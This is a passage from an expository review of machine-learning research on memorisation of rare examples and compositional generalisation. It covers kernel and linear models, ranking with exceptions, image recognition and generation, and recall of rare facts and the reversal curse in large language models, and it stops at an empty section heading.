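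Limits on memorising should harm rare groups most, since they have the fewest other examples to learn from. Differential privacy imposes such a limit by guaranteeing that no single training example can change the model much. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training reached 98% accuracy on digits, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. He also cites evidence that accuracy falls more for groups with less data. However, private training also adds noise, which can lower accuracy on its own.

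Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less compute. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its representation, and retrained only the readout on each random subset. This method found only 38 memorised images instead of 18,099. The frozen representation placed rare images close to others of their class, so the readout could label them without being trained on them. So most of the memorising had happened in the earlier layers, which a kernel model doesn't train.

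### Combining features that appeared only once

In these experiments, a memorised image helps only with images that resemble it. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) show that a learner can sometimes combine two things it has seen once each.

Suppose only one toy in the workshop's log has gold leaf. It took 62 minutes. Its colour, shape and size, whose effects the workshop knows well from other toys, predict 47, so the gold leaf must add 15. A different toy is the only one with brass wheels, and the same calculation shows that they add 9 minutes. A toy with both should take 24 minutes more than its common features predict, although no toy in the log has both. A lookup table would store the 62 minutes for the exact toy with gold leaf, but could not use it to estimate the effect of gold leaf on any other toy.

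Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with more features than training examples. Each feature is present with its own probability, these probabilities have a long tail, and a typical example contains only a few features. As in kernel models, gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to the best-fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

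The proof relies on counting which features occur together. Many examples contain only common features, and these examples determine the effects of all the common features. Most of the remaining examples contain just one rare feature. Subtracting the common effects from such an example leaves the effect of its rare feature, as with the gold leaf. If two rare features each appear only once, in the same example, the data determine only the sum of their effects. Few rare features are in this position when the tail falls off fast enough.

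Without noise, the model recovers almost all the features in the training data exactly. With noise of variance σ², the estimate for a feature that appeared once includes the noise from its single example. This adds roughly σ² × t to the expected squared error on a test case that combines t such features. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors grew when the distribution of features had a heavy tail, because rare features then occurred together more often.

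Whether a neural network does the same depends on its architecture. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to predict the sum of three handwritten digits. Low digits were common in the 32,000 training examples and high digits were rare. The digit 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 appeared 955 times, and the team varied the number of 9s from about 100 to 550. Every test case contained an image of a 9 that the network had not seen before, and most of the digit combinations had never occurred in training.

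Three of the networks processed each digit separately and then combined the results using addition, a linear layer or a small two-layer network. A fourth treated the three digits as the colour channels of one picture, so its first layer mixed them. The first three predicted the sums well, with test losses that stayed below about 2.5. The fourth had losses of roughly 10 to 18.

The team then added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in many alphabets. Each character stood for a number from 0 to 9 and appeared in exactly one training example. Each test case contained two of these characters, which never occurred together in training.

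| How the network handles the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the fourth had memorised its examples too. It had probably stored answers for whole triples, while the others stored a value for each character. As with the gold leaf, what a learner can do with a memorised case depends on which part of the input it stores the answer for.

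Strong weight decay raised the training loss only slightly but made the first three networks much worse on the new combinations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that memorising the single examples made the combinations possible. Weight decay also affects everything else a network learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. The test also reused the same ten character images, so it shows that networks can combine memorised images but doesn't show that they can recognise a character in new handwriting after one example.

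Zhou and colleagues also helped the successful networks by designing them around the known fact that the three digits contribute separately. They note that memorising can also harm generalisation to new combinations, for example when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur with another feature that explains the answer.

### A rule and its facts in one network

The effect of gold leaf can be added to the other effects, but some cases fit no rule. For example, English speakers form the past tense of "jump" by adding "-ed", but have to memorise "went" separately. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reduces the problem of learning a rule while memorising exceptions to a form that can be solved mathematically.

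Each input is a long list of random numbers. For most training inputs, a fixed rule determines the label: multiply the numbers by hidden weights, add up the results, and take the sign. For the remaining share, ε, a coin toss decides the label, and these examples are the *facts*. The learner doesn't know which examples are facts. Farné and colleagues measure two errors:

- The *generalisation error* is the share of new inputs on which the learner's answer differs from the rule.
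- The *memorisation error* is the share of facts for which the learner fails to give the label it saw in training.

The learner cannot distinguish facts from labelling mistakes. The facts' labels are coin tosses, so half of them agree with the rule, and with ε = 0.2 one training label in ten contradicts it. Unlike with mistakes, the learner is scored on whether it reproduces the facts' labels. A learner that finds the exact rule and ignores everything else has a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50%.

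A kernel model can do well on both the rule and the facts, but a linear classifier can't, because it has only one set of weights for both. When the inputs are very high-dimensional, only two properties of the kernel matter. One is the strength A of its linear part, which learns the rule by carrying information from one input to another. The other is the strength B of the rest, which stores facts by responding almost only to the exact training input.

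Training also includes a penalty λ on the squared readout weights. With squared error as the training loss, Farné and colleagues' result for the best penalty means that the generalisation error is lowest when

λ + B = A × (π / (2 × (1 − ε)²) − 1)

λ and B appear as a sum because both stop the linear part from adjusting to fit the facts. The penalty λ leaves the facts partly unfitted, while B stores them separately. If B is smaller than the right-hand side, the learner needs a positive λ to learn the rule as well as possible, and it then forgets some of the facts. If B equals the right-hand side, the best λ is zero, and the learner recalls every fact and still learns the rule as well as possible. If B is larger, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

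The ideal B is about 0.94 × A when 10% of the examples are facts, 1.45 × A at 20% and 5.3 × A at 50%. The larger the share of facts, the more of the kernel has to respond to individual inputs.

In one setting where facts made up 10% of the data, the kernel model's lowest generalisation error was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The gap widens with more data, because four times as many examples eventually halve the kernel model's error but cut the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still recall the facts.

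They also tested the idea on photographs from CIFAR-10. Cats were labelled +1 and dogs −1, while cars were given random labels, which served as the facts. Kernel models showed the same kind of trade-off as the theory. They then trained two convolutional networks, one with two layers and one with four, on 6,144 images, 1,228 of them cars. Each network had about 2.7 million parameters. They trained the networks without a penalty, froze their representations, and refitted the readouts with penalties of many sizes.

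With a random, untrained representation, the readout that was best at telling new cats from dogs got a large share of the car labels wrong. A trained two-layer network did better on both tasks, but improving one still made the other worse. With the trained four-layer network, the readout that was best on cats and dogs also labelled every car correctly.

So a network that learns its representation can avoid a trade-off that fixed representations impose. The cars were an easy kind of fact, though, because they look nothing like cats or dogs. Unlike an irregular verb or a mislabelled cat, they don't contradict a rule that holds for similar examples. Farné and colleagues also caution that the experiment doesn't show how training produces such a representation, or that the extra layers alone are responsible.

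### An ordered list with one exception

Cheng and Lippl studied exceptions that contradict the rule. In their main example, nine teams are ranked from 1 to 9, and the learner is trained on results between neighbours, such as team 1 beating team 2. Training also includes one result that breaks the order, in which team 6 beats team 4. This creates a loop, since team 4 beats team 5 and team 5 beats team 6. A sensible learner would remember the loop and still conclude that team 3 beats team 7.

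As in an ordinary ranking, a kernel model predicts an unseen pair by subtracting one team's score from the other's. For a training pair, it can add a stored correction that applies to that pair alone. The scores can't represent the loop, so the corrections have to. Here are two sets of scores that both give a difference of 1 for every pair of neighbours outside the loop:

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
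|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level loop | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Small scores | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With the level loop, each of the three loop results needs a correction of only 1, and team 3 correctly ranks above team 7. But the scores are large, and their squares add up to 28. The squares of the small scores add up to only 10, but the loop results then need larger corrections, and team 3 wrongly ranks below team 7.

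Training minimises the squared weights and ends up between these two extremes, at a point that depends on how small the weights can be when the model stores a correction for an exact pair. In the notation used earlier for kernel models, the exact pair has weight 1 − 2S. According to Cheng and Lippl's formula, with nine teams and no penalty on the weights, the model ranks team 3 below team 7 once this weight exceeds one third. A network with one random ReLU layer has a weight of about 0.15 and ranks the two teams correctly, but adding enough random layers would raise the weight above one third.

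Without the exception, a kernel model makes this kind of mistake only if it is a pure lookup table. One contradictory result can therefore cause wrong predictions about teams that had no part in it. Longer ordered sections on either side of the loop make the problem much worse, while a longer loop has less effect.

A penalty on the weights also makes it worse. It shrinks the stored corrections, so the scores have more influence on the predictions for the training pairs. Since the scores typically rise from team 4 to team 6, the model starts to predict that 5 beats 4 and 6 beats 5, both of which contradict its training data. It gets these ordinary results next to the exception wrong while it still gets the exception right.

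Penalties usually help with noisy data because, like partial pooling, they keep a learner from relying too much on a few unreliable observations. Cheng and Lippl's training results contain no noise, so the penalty only removes correct information. With strong weight decay, Zhou and colleagues' networks likewise did worse on new combinations. Before penalising memorisation, an engineer needs some idea of whether the odd cases in the data are errors or real exceptions.

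Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four language models on such rankings, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about which of two baseball teams, invented teams or poker hands would win. Poker is a realistic test because some starting hands do form loops. When they sampled hands that fitted their training pattern, Cheng and Lippl found that the order outside the loop usually held, as the task assumes.

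The models mostly did better than chance on new pairs from the same side of the loop, such as teams 1 and 3. Their accuracy varied much more on pairs from opposite sides and on the loop itself. Some models were highly accurate, while others scored below 50%, which indicates a systematic error rather than a failure to learn.

When the researchers retrained only the readout and strengthened the penalty, accuracy on team 3 against team 7 eventually fell below chance, while accuracy on same-side pairs never did. Accuracy also fell faster for the two ordinary results in the loop than for the exception. Both findings match the theory, but they are a weak test of it because a readout on a frozen representation is itself a kernel model.

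Fine-tuning all the weights is a stronger test, and there too the models generalised less well across the loop than on one side of it. Adding teams outside the loop harmed generalisation more than lengthening the loop did, again as the theory predicts. The theory also matched the broad pattern of results for LoRA, a common method that trains only a limited set of additions to the weights. It didn't match the effect of changing the rank, which sets how complex these additions can be. Lowering the rank often improved accuracy on the loop, although it might be expected to act like a stronger penalty.

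## Do image models recognise and generate unseen combinations?

An image model has to infer factors such as colour and shape from pixels. In recognition, the model receives a picture, such as a red star, and predicts its colour and shape. In generation, it receives those labels and produces the picture. In either task, it may succeed on every combination in its training data and still fail on a new combination of the same colours and shapes.

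### How many combinations a network has to see

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to name two factors in each image. Each factor has n values, and each value appears in training with exactly k values of the other factor. For coloured digits with n = 3 and k = 2, training covers six of the nine cells:

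| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | – |
| Green | – | seen | seen |
| Blue | seen | – | seen |

On five image collections, the networks named both factors almost perfectly for seen combinations, but accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on unseen ones. In each collection, accuracy on one factor fell by only 3% to 17%, so the large drops must come from the other. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. The team kept the version from each training run that did best on the test, which favoured the networks.

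This may be because no red image in training shows a 2, so redness counts as evidence against 2. That helps the network fit its training images but misleads it on every red 2 in the test, much like the shortcut bias in kernel models.

Adding more images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. With four times as many, accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%. However, that experiment used k = 1, so each colour always came with the same digit, and the network couldn't learn from any number of images whether the label "2" referred to a shape or a colour. A further test with k = 2, on photographs of real objects, is better evidence, and extra images of the seen combinations didn't help there either.

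Training on more varied combinations did help. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training images, accuracy on unseen pairs was 66% when each value had four partners and 95% when it had eight. Adding values while keeping the number of partners per value fixed also raised accuracy, although training then covered a smaller share of the possible combinations. But on a collection of abstract shapes with 14 values per factor, networks that had seen 13 of the 14 partners of each value still reached only 80%, and a vision transformer reached 66%.

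### Representations that add up

Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' representations to see what had changed. A representation is *linearly factored* if the vector for a red star is a vector for red plus a vector for star. Such a representation is an additive table with a vector in each cell, so the rectangle rule applies to every entry.

The team measured how much of the variation between representations such sums explain (R²). As training covered more of the table, the networks passed through three stages:

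- Below about 10% of combinations, even a new readout trained on the whole table recovered the factors less than 80% of the time. On unseen combinations, the original network was at chance.
- Between 25% and 75%, a new readout recovered the factors perfectly, but the original network named only 60% to 80% of them correctly in unseen combinations. The information was there, in a form that its own readout couldn't use for new pairs.
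- Above 75%, R² exceeded 0.8, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% for most collections.

If a representation is perfectly additive, far fewer combinations are enough. Uselis and colleagues prove that with k = 2, a linear readout can learn to identify all the unseen combinations. Their design pairs value 1 of the first factor with values 1 and 2 of the second, value 2 with values 2 and 3, and so on, until the last value is paired with itself and value 1. These 2n cells link all the rows and columns in a single ring, so the graph is connected and the missing vectors can be found by addition and subtraction. One of the 2n cells is redundant. The proof wrongly treats all 2n equations as independent, but it also requires each factor's vectors to sum to zero, which supplies the missing equation.

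Seeing each value in two combinations is not always enough. In the two-block table of toys, each colour also came with two shapes, but no path linked the blocks. The readout must also separate the colour part of a vector from the shape part. The proof therefore assumes the two factors' vectors are independent of each other, which is impossible when there are too many values for the number of dimensions.

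The team then tested models that others had already trained on many images. *CLIP* learned to give each image a vector close to that of its caption. *DINO* learned from images alone. The team calculated a vector for each value from two combinations and used these vectors to classify unseen combinations. In every collection, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one factor, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, did best on shape, size and orientation.

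In a second test, the team froze the pretrained representations and trained a small network to read the factors from them. These are its accuracies on unseen combinations of the abstract shapes, by the share of combinations used to train it:

| Pretrained model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
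| DINO, large vision transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Linear readouts usually did worse. Pretraining helped, since all these models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but the readout still needed varied combinations.

### What a representation must look like if readouts are to transfer

High accuracy and additive representations appeared together in these experiments, but that doesn't show that a network needs additive representations to generalise. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that it does need them under certain conditions.

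They consider a fixed network that turns images into vectors, and a linear readout for each of k factors (k now stands for the number of factors). Each factor has two values. Gradient descent trains the readouts with cross-entropy, a standard loss that rewards a high probability for the correct value. The readouts must meet three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there is some vector that the readouts would classify as that combination.
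- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted training set name every combination correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets give exactly the same probabilities for every image.

The permitted sets can be all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half the total and the smallest number that guarantees that both values of every factor appear. Alternatively, they can be all the L-shaped sets of k + 1 combinations.

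Under these conditions, each vector must be a sum of one part per factor, and the parts must be orthogonal. For example, the step from blue to red must be at right angles to the step from circle to star. This is because gradient descent, if it runs long enough, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Stability forces the boundary for colour to be perpendicular to the step from blue to red. Changing the shape must not affect the colour score, so the step from circle to star must run parallel to this boundary. In the same two-valued setting, a sum of orthogonal parts is also sufficient for generalisation.

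The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on stability, and Uselis and colleagues call exact stability an idealisation. They construct examples without stability in which linear readouts classify every combination correctly, although the best sums explain as little as 32% of the variation. This is possible because each vector can move within its own region of the space without changing the answer. The proof also assumes that the network stays fixed while the readouts' training set changes, whereas in practice people train the network itself on one data set.

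A second result, which does not require stability, is that linear readouts can identify every combination only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are factors, however many values each factor has. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions can't separate the eight combinations of three two-valued factors.

The team compared several generations of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP with a different training loss) with this ideal. The test images varied in four to seven factors. One dominant factor alone can raise R², so they first rescaled the vectors to vary equally in all directions. Sums of parts then explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the trained models, compared with 12% to 42% in an untrained network, depending on the image collection.

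The parts were also close to orthogonal. The cosine similarity between the directions of different factors averaged about 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Models with more additive representations named more unseen combinations correctly. This fits the theory, but the models also differ in size and training data, so it doesn't show that additivity caused the higher accuracy.

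### Which unusual combinations CLIP recognises

Tests on invented shapes do not show how well CLIP handles ordinary photographs. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched CLIP's training data for 945 kinds of object. They counted an object as present when the caption named it and an image tagger found it in the picture. They selected test photographs whose objects had each appeared in training, but never all together.

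CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. It found photographs about as well for the new combinations as for known ones, and captions only slightly less well. This held for models trained on data sets of very different sizes.

Each object's frequency in the training data predicted success well. For two objects with frequencies f1 and f2, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean, √(f1 × f2), as the predictor. Pairing an object seen 100,000 times with one seen 10 times therefore gives the same score as pairing two objects seen 1,000 times each. They chose this mean because finding the right picture requires recognising both objects, so the two chances of success multiply. A rare object lowers performance on every combination that contains it, and the researchers recommend balancing how often objects occur in the training data.

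This is good evidence that CLIP reuses what it learns about objects, but the task is fairly easy. A system could find the right photograph by checking for each object separately, without working out which one is red or which is on top. Wiedemer and colleagues expect performance to be harder to predict when those details matter. A photograph of three objects also counted as new even if CLIP had seen every pair of them together.

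The frequency of single objects doesn't show whether two common things rarely occur together. *Pointwise mutual information* measures this by comparing how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance. Suppose "cat" is in 1% of captions and "piano" in 0.1%. By chance, they would share one caption in 100,000. If they share only one in a million, the ratio is 0.1 and the score, which is the ratio's logarithm, is negative. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses this score to separate the effect of unusual pairings from that of rare objects. It measures the effect of unusual pairings as the difference in accuracy between the top and bottom 5% of scores.

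Partial exposure to a style can also do harm. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of natural images and other styles, such as paintings and clip art. All the mixtures included natural images of every object, and the models had to name objects in sketches by choosing from a fixed list. Here are the results for one set of test objects:

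| Added to the natural images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects on the list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects not on the list | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of other objects on the list | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that include the test objects | 44.3% |

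Training on sketches of other listed objects made the models slightly worse at naming the test objects. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models were learning a shortcut. If the training sketches show cats but never dogs, and both names are on the list, a model can learn that a sketch is unlikely to be a dog. The missing red 2 could mislead a network in the same way. To test for the shortcut, Kempf and colleagues trained the models on sketches of objects that weren't on the list, and accuracy rose by about eight or nine points.

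Adding other styles helped more than adding sketches alone. But no mixture of styles let the models name very crude drawings from the game *Quick, Draw!* unless they had trained on drawings of the same objects. Kempf and colleagues found that these drawings shared few internal features with the other styles, so the models had little to reuse.

### Does the design of the network matter?

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) compares many network designs on six image collections, in more than 5,000 training runs. It also measures how new the test combinations are, using an index c, which is the smallest number of values that any test case shares with its closest training case. For example, if the closest training case to a small red star is a small red circle, they share two values, "small" and "red". When c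 = 1, some test cases share only one value with their closest training case.

Every network failed at c = 0, where the test includes values missing from training, and almost every network was perfect when all the test combinations had appeared in training. In between, accuracy usually rose with c, even though the amount of training data stayed the same. On two collections, most networks did poorly at c = 1 but scored close to 100% for every c strictly between 1 and the number of factors. A network can treat "small red" as a single unit and still pass the easier tests, as long as that pair occurred in training. Two studies that use different values of c may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

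Among networks that processed all the factors together, ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, did best. Pretrained networks generally did worse than those trained from scratch, contrary to what Uselis and colleagues found. Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, which may damage a useful representation, while Uselis and colleagues kept them frozen. Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't produce the late improvement seen in grokking.

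The most successful approach used a separate network for each factor, which raised average accuracy by 21 points over ConvNeXt. But this required four to seven times as many parameters as a single network. The team therefore tried separating only the first layer and sharing the rest, a design they call an Attribute Invariant Network. Only errors in naming the shape then change the first layer of the shape branch. The table shows the hardest test, c = 1, for a small ResNet, where an answer counts only if every factor is right:

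| Collection | One network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (real objects) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle figures) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (scenes of simple objects) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Separate first layers increased the number of parameters by 6% to 16% and raised accuracy by an average of 23 points across the six collections. Much of this gain came from I-RAVEN, without which the average would be about 17 points. Separation doesn't prevent every shortcut, because the branch that classifies digits still receives their colour. The designer also has to know the factors and label them in every training image.

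### Drawing new combinations

Some image generators, called *diffusion models*, learn to remove noise from pictures, so they predict continuous quantities. They generate a picture by starting from pure noise. Others convert each patch of a picture into an entry from a fixed codebook and predict hidden entries much as a language model predicts words. Their loss treats every wrong entry as equally wrong, even one that looks almost the same as the right one.

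Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, found that a diffusion model, DiT, generated unseen combinations better than a codebook model, MaskGIT. They trained both on faces with only four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. DiT drew a convincing unsmiling man with blond hair, a combination it had never seen, while MaskGIT produced a badly distorted picture.

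DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so the team compared them with two intermediate designs:

| Model | Predicts hidden parts | Output | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | Yes | Codebook entries | Probability of the correct entry |
| GIVT | Yes | Continuous | Probability of the correct values |
| MAR | Yes | Continuous | Denoising |
| DiT | No | Continuous | Denoising |

On pictures of simple shapes, generation of unseen combinations improved most between MaskGIT and GIVT, when the output became continuous. Changing the loss to denoising helped less. Predicting hidden parts wasn't the problem, and neither was compressing pictures with a codebook, as long as the generator's training objective was continuous. However, the change from MaskGIT to GIVT also switched the generator's input from codebook entries to continuous values, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of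 input and output.

Farid and colleagues also added a second loss to MaskGIT, which required it to predict its own continuous internal vectors for hidden patches from the visible ones. This restored part of the missing ability and made the groups of internal units that the network used for different combinations overlap less. They think that continuous losses make it easier for a network to keep the factors apart, but say that current tools can't confirm this.

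Training labels also affect whether a generator can produce new combinations. DiT did so reliably when it was trained with the exact value of every factor. Replacing exact values with coarse categories, such as "red" for a particular hue, made it fail on some new combinations. Leaving out each label at random 10% of the time made it fail on several, and doing both was worst. It failed even though it received every label at test time. When a label is missing in training, the network has to infer the factor from the picture, and a few combinations may not be enough to show which factors vary independently. Captions on the web are usually coarse and incomplete, so ordinary image generators probably have the same problem.

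In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a continuous version and a codebook version of a model that continues driving videos. They held out two of the six combinations of time of day (day or night) and direction (left, straight or right). On these two, the continuous version scored about 2.6 and 3.1 times as high as the codebook version, though both scores were modest.

### Learning the rule before copying

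An image generator that produces valid new images may still end up copying its training data. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, measured when each happens. Their images have 36 black or white pixels, divided into equal groups, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels. This rule is a pure interaction, because a pixel's colour can be predicted only from all the other pixels in its group together. With groups of three, each group has four valid patterns, so there are 4¹², or about 17 million, valid images. The researchers trained diffusion models on 4,096 of them.

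They counted the rule as learned once 90% of generated images obeyed it, and copying as started once 10% matched a training image. For their standard model, the time needed to learn the rule depended strongly on the size of the groups:

| Pixels per group | Valid patterns per group | Training steps to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 4 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | 8 | about 100,000 |
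| 6 | 32 | learned unreliably |
| 9 | 256 | not learned in 1,000,000 |

Copying started at about the same time for every rule. For N training images, it began after roughly

35 × N^1.14 steps

Copying began after about 460,000 steps with 4,096 images, and doubling the number of images multiplied that time by 2.2. Between learning the rule and starting to copy, the model generated images that were both valid and new, a period called the *innovation window*. With groups of six, there was no window for 1,024 or 2,048 training images, because copying began before the model had learned the rule. With 4,096 or more, the model could learn the rule first. More data helped by delaying copying, and hardly changed how fast the model learned the rule. Larger models learned the rule sooner but also began copying sooner, so their window wasn't necessarily longer.

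The models quickly learned to draw images with a fixed total number of black pixels, so a rule that involves all 36 pixels isn't necessarily hard to learn. Counting adds up each pixel's separate contribution, whereas the even-number rule depends on an interaction among all the pixels in a group.

Most of the valid groups that the models drew had appeared in training, and the new images were new because they combined these groups differently. In the terms used for the toys, each group is a factor and each valid pattern is one of its values. The models had stored the values and learned to combine them freely. With groups of nine, the models didn't learn the rule even though each of the 256 patterns occurred about 16 times at each position in the training images, so a lack of examples of the patterns doesn't explain the failure.

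As in the regression experiments with few tasks, longer training favours memorising, because a generator does best on its training objective when it reproduces only the training images. If training stops early, the model has learned the rule but does not yet copy those images.

Wang and colleagues found the same two stages when they trained GPT-style transformers to predict pixels one at a time. These models learned the rule sooner than the diffusion models, but they also started copying much sooner, so they had less time between learning the rule and copying.

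## Do large language models cope with rare and unseen cases?

A language model has to store an arbitrary *fact*, such as the year a particular library opened, because the opening years of other libraries don't help it find the answer. English speakers have to store "went" in the same way. But the formula for the slope of the line through two points, (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), is the same for every pair of points, so a model that has learned this *procedure* can find the slope for points that never appeared in its training data.

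Rarity affects procedures as well as facts, even though it should matter very little for procedures. This is partly because many tasks mix the two. Turning an English sentence into the passive follows a general rule, but only some verbs allow it, and a learner has to find out which. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested language models on grammatical constructions with common and rare words. In one set of passive sentences, seven models preferred the grammatical version 80.4% of the time on average with common words, but 65.8% with the rarest. With causative verbs, the scores were almost equal, at 73.8% and 74.1%. When the models were asked for a yes-or-no judgement instead, accuracy on the causatives fell from 93.1% to 83.9%, so the size of the effect also depends on how it is measured.

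### Early findings

Researchers first found frequency effects in models that are now old. Research from 2022, summarised in the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), found that models answered numerical questions more accurately when the terms in them appeared more often in the pretraining data. In studies from 2023 and 2024, models struggled with rare facts, which researchers usually attributed to limited capacity.

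*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The same rule decodes any message, but the models did better when the correct answer was a likely sentence. GPT-4 sometimes replaced the real message with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do," a mistake it would not make if it only applied the rule.

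### Rare facts in current models

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished these failures in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the answer after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. It *knows* the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage, two in the order of the text and two in reverse. A model counts as able to answer a question if more than half of its gradable answers to it are right.

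GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, which here means writing out intermediate text before the answer, they still failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. The team used page views as a measure of rarity. For Gemini 3 Pro, the most and least viewed fifths of the pages compare as follows:

| | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
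| Encoded facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts known with thinking | about 96% | about 83% |

Storing facts is still the main problem for small models. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the thinking-optimised models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. None of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

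The encoding rates may somewhat overestimate how many facts the models have stored. The passages averaged over a hundred words and may have contained clues to the answer, although the team tried to remove facts that a model could guess. Developers are also likely to include Wikipedia in training, even its little-viewed pages. A fact that appears once on an obscure website may be much less likely to be stored. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that existing evaluations hide failures on such rare facts.

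Longer answers show a similar gap. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of GPT-5's descriptions at 0.74 to 0.88 for popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. Rare facts are also easier to lose. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) damaged models by compressing them or disturbing their weights. In both of its recall tasks, every model lost facts with rare answers first. An engineer who compresses a model therefore can't rely on its average score to show that it still recalls rare facts.

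### Facts asked in reverse

If Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. The *reversal curse* is a model's failure to say who Bob's wife is after training only on the first statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that a fair test needs a statement with a valid inverse. "Alice was born in Leeds", for instance, doesn't determine who was born in Leeds.

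The failure to reverse facts is clear when researchers control the training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts stated in only one direction. Its success rate on the reversed questions was close to zero. Adding training data that they call an identity bridge raised the rate to 50%, so the ordinary model design doesn't make reversal impossible.

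Large models do much better on facts from Wikipedia. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the questions followed the order of the text, and 74% when they reversed it. Thinking reduced the gap from nine points to two. With multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

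GPT-5's high score could have other explanations. A model given several names can check each one in the forward direction, testing whether Alice's husband is Bob, then whether Carol's is. Thinking may let a model come up with candidate names and check them the same way. Many Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so GPT-5 may have been trained on the reversed statement. Its score therefore doesn't conflict with the near-zero result for new facts that a model has seen in only one direction.

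### Rare versions of familiar procedures

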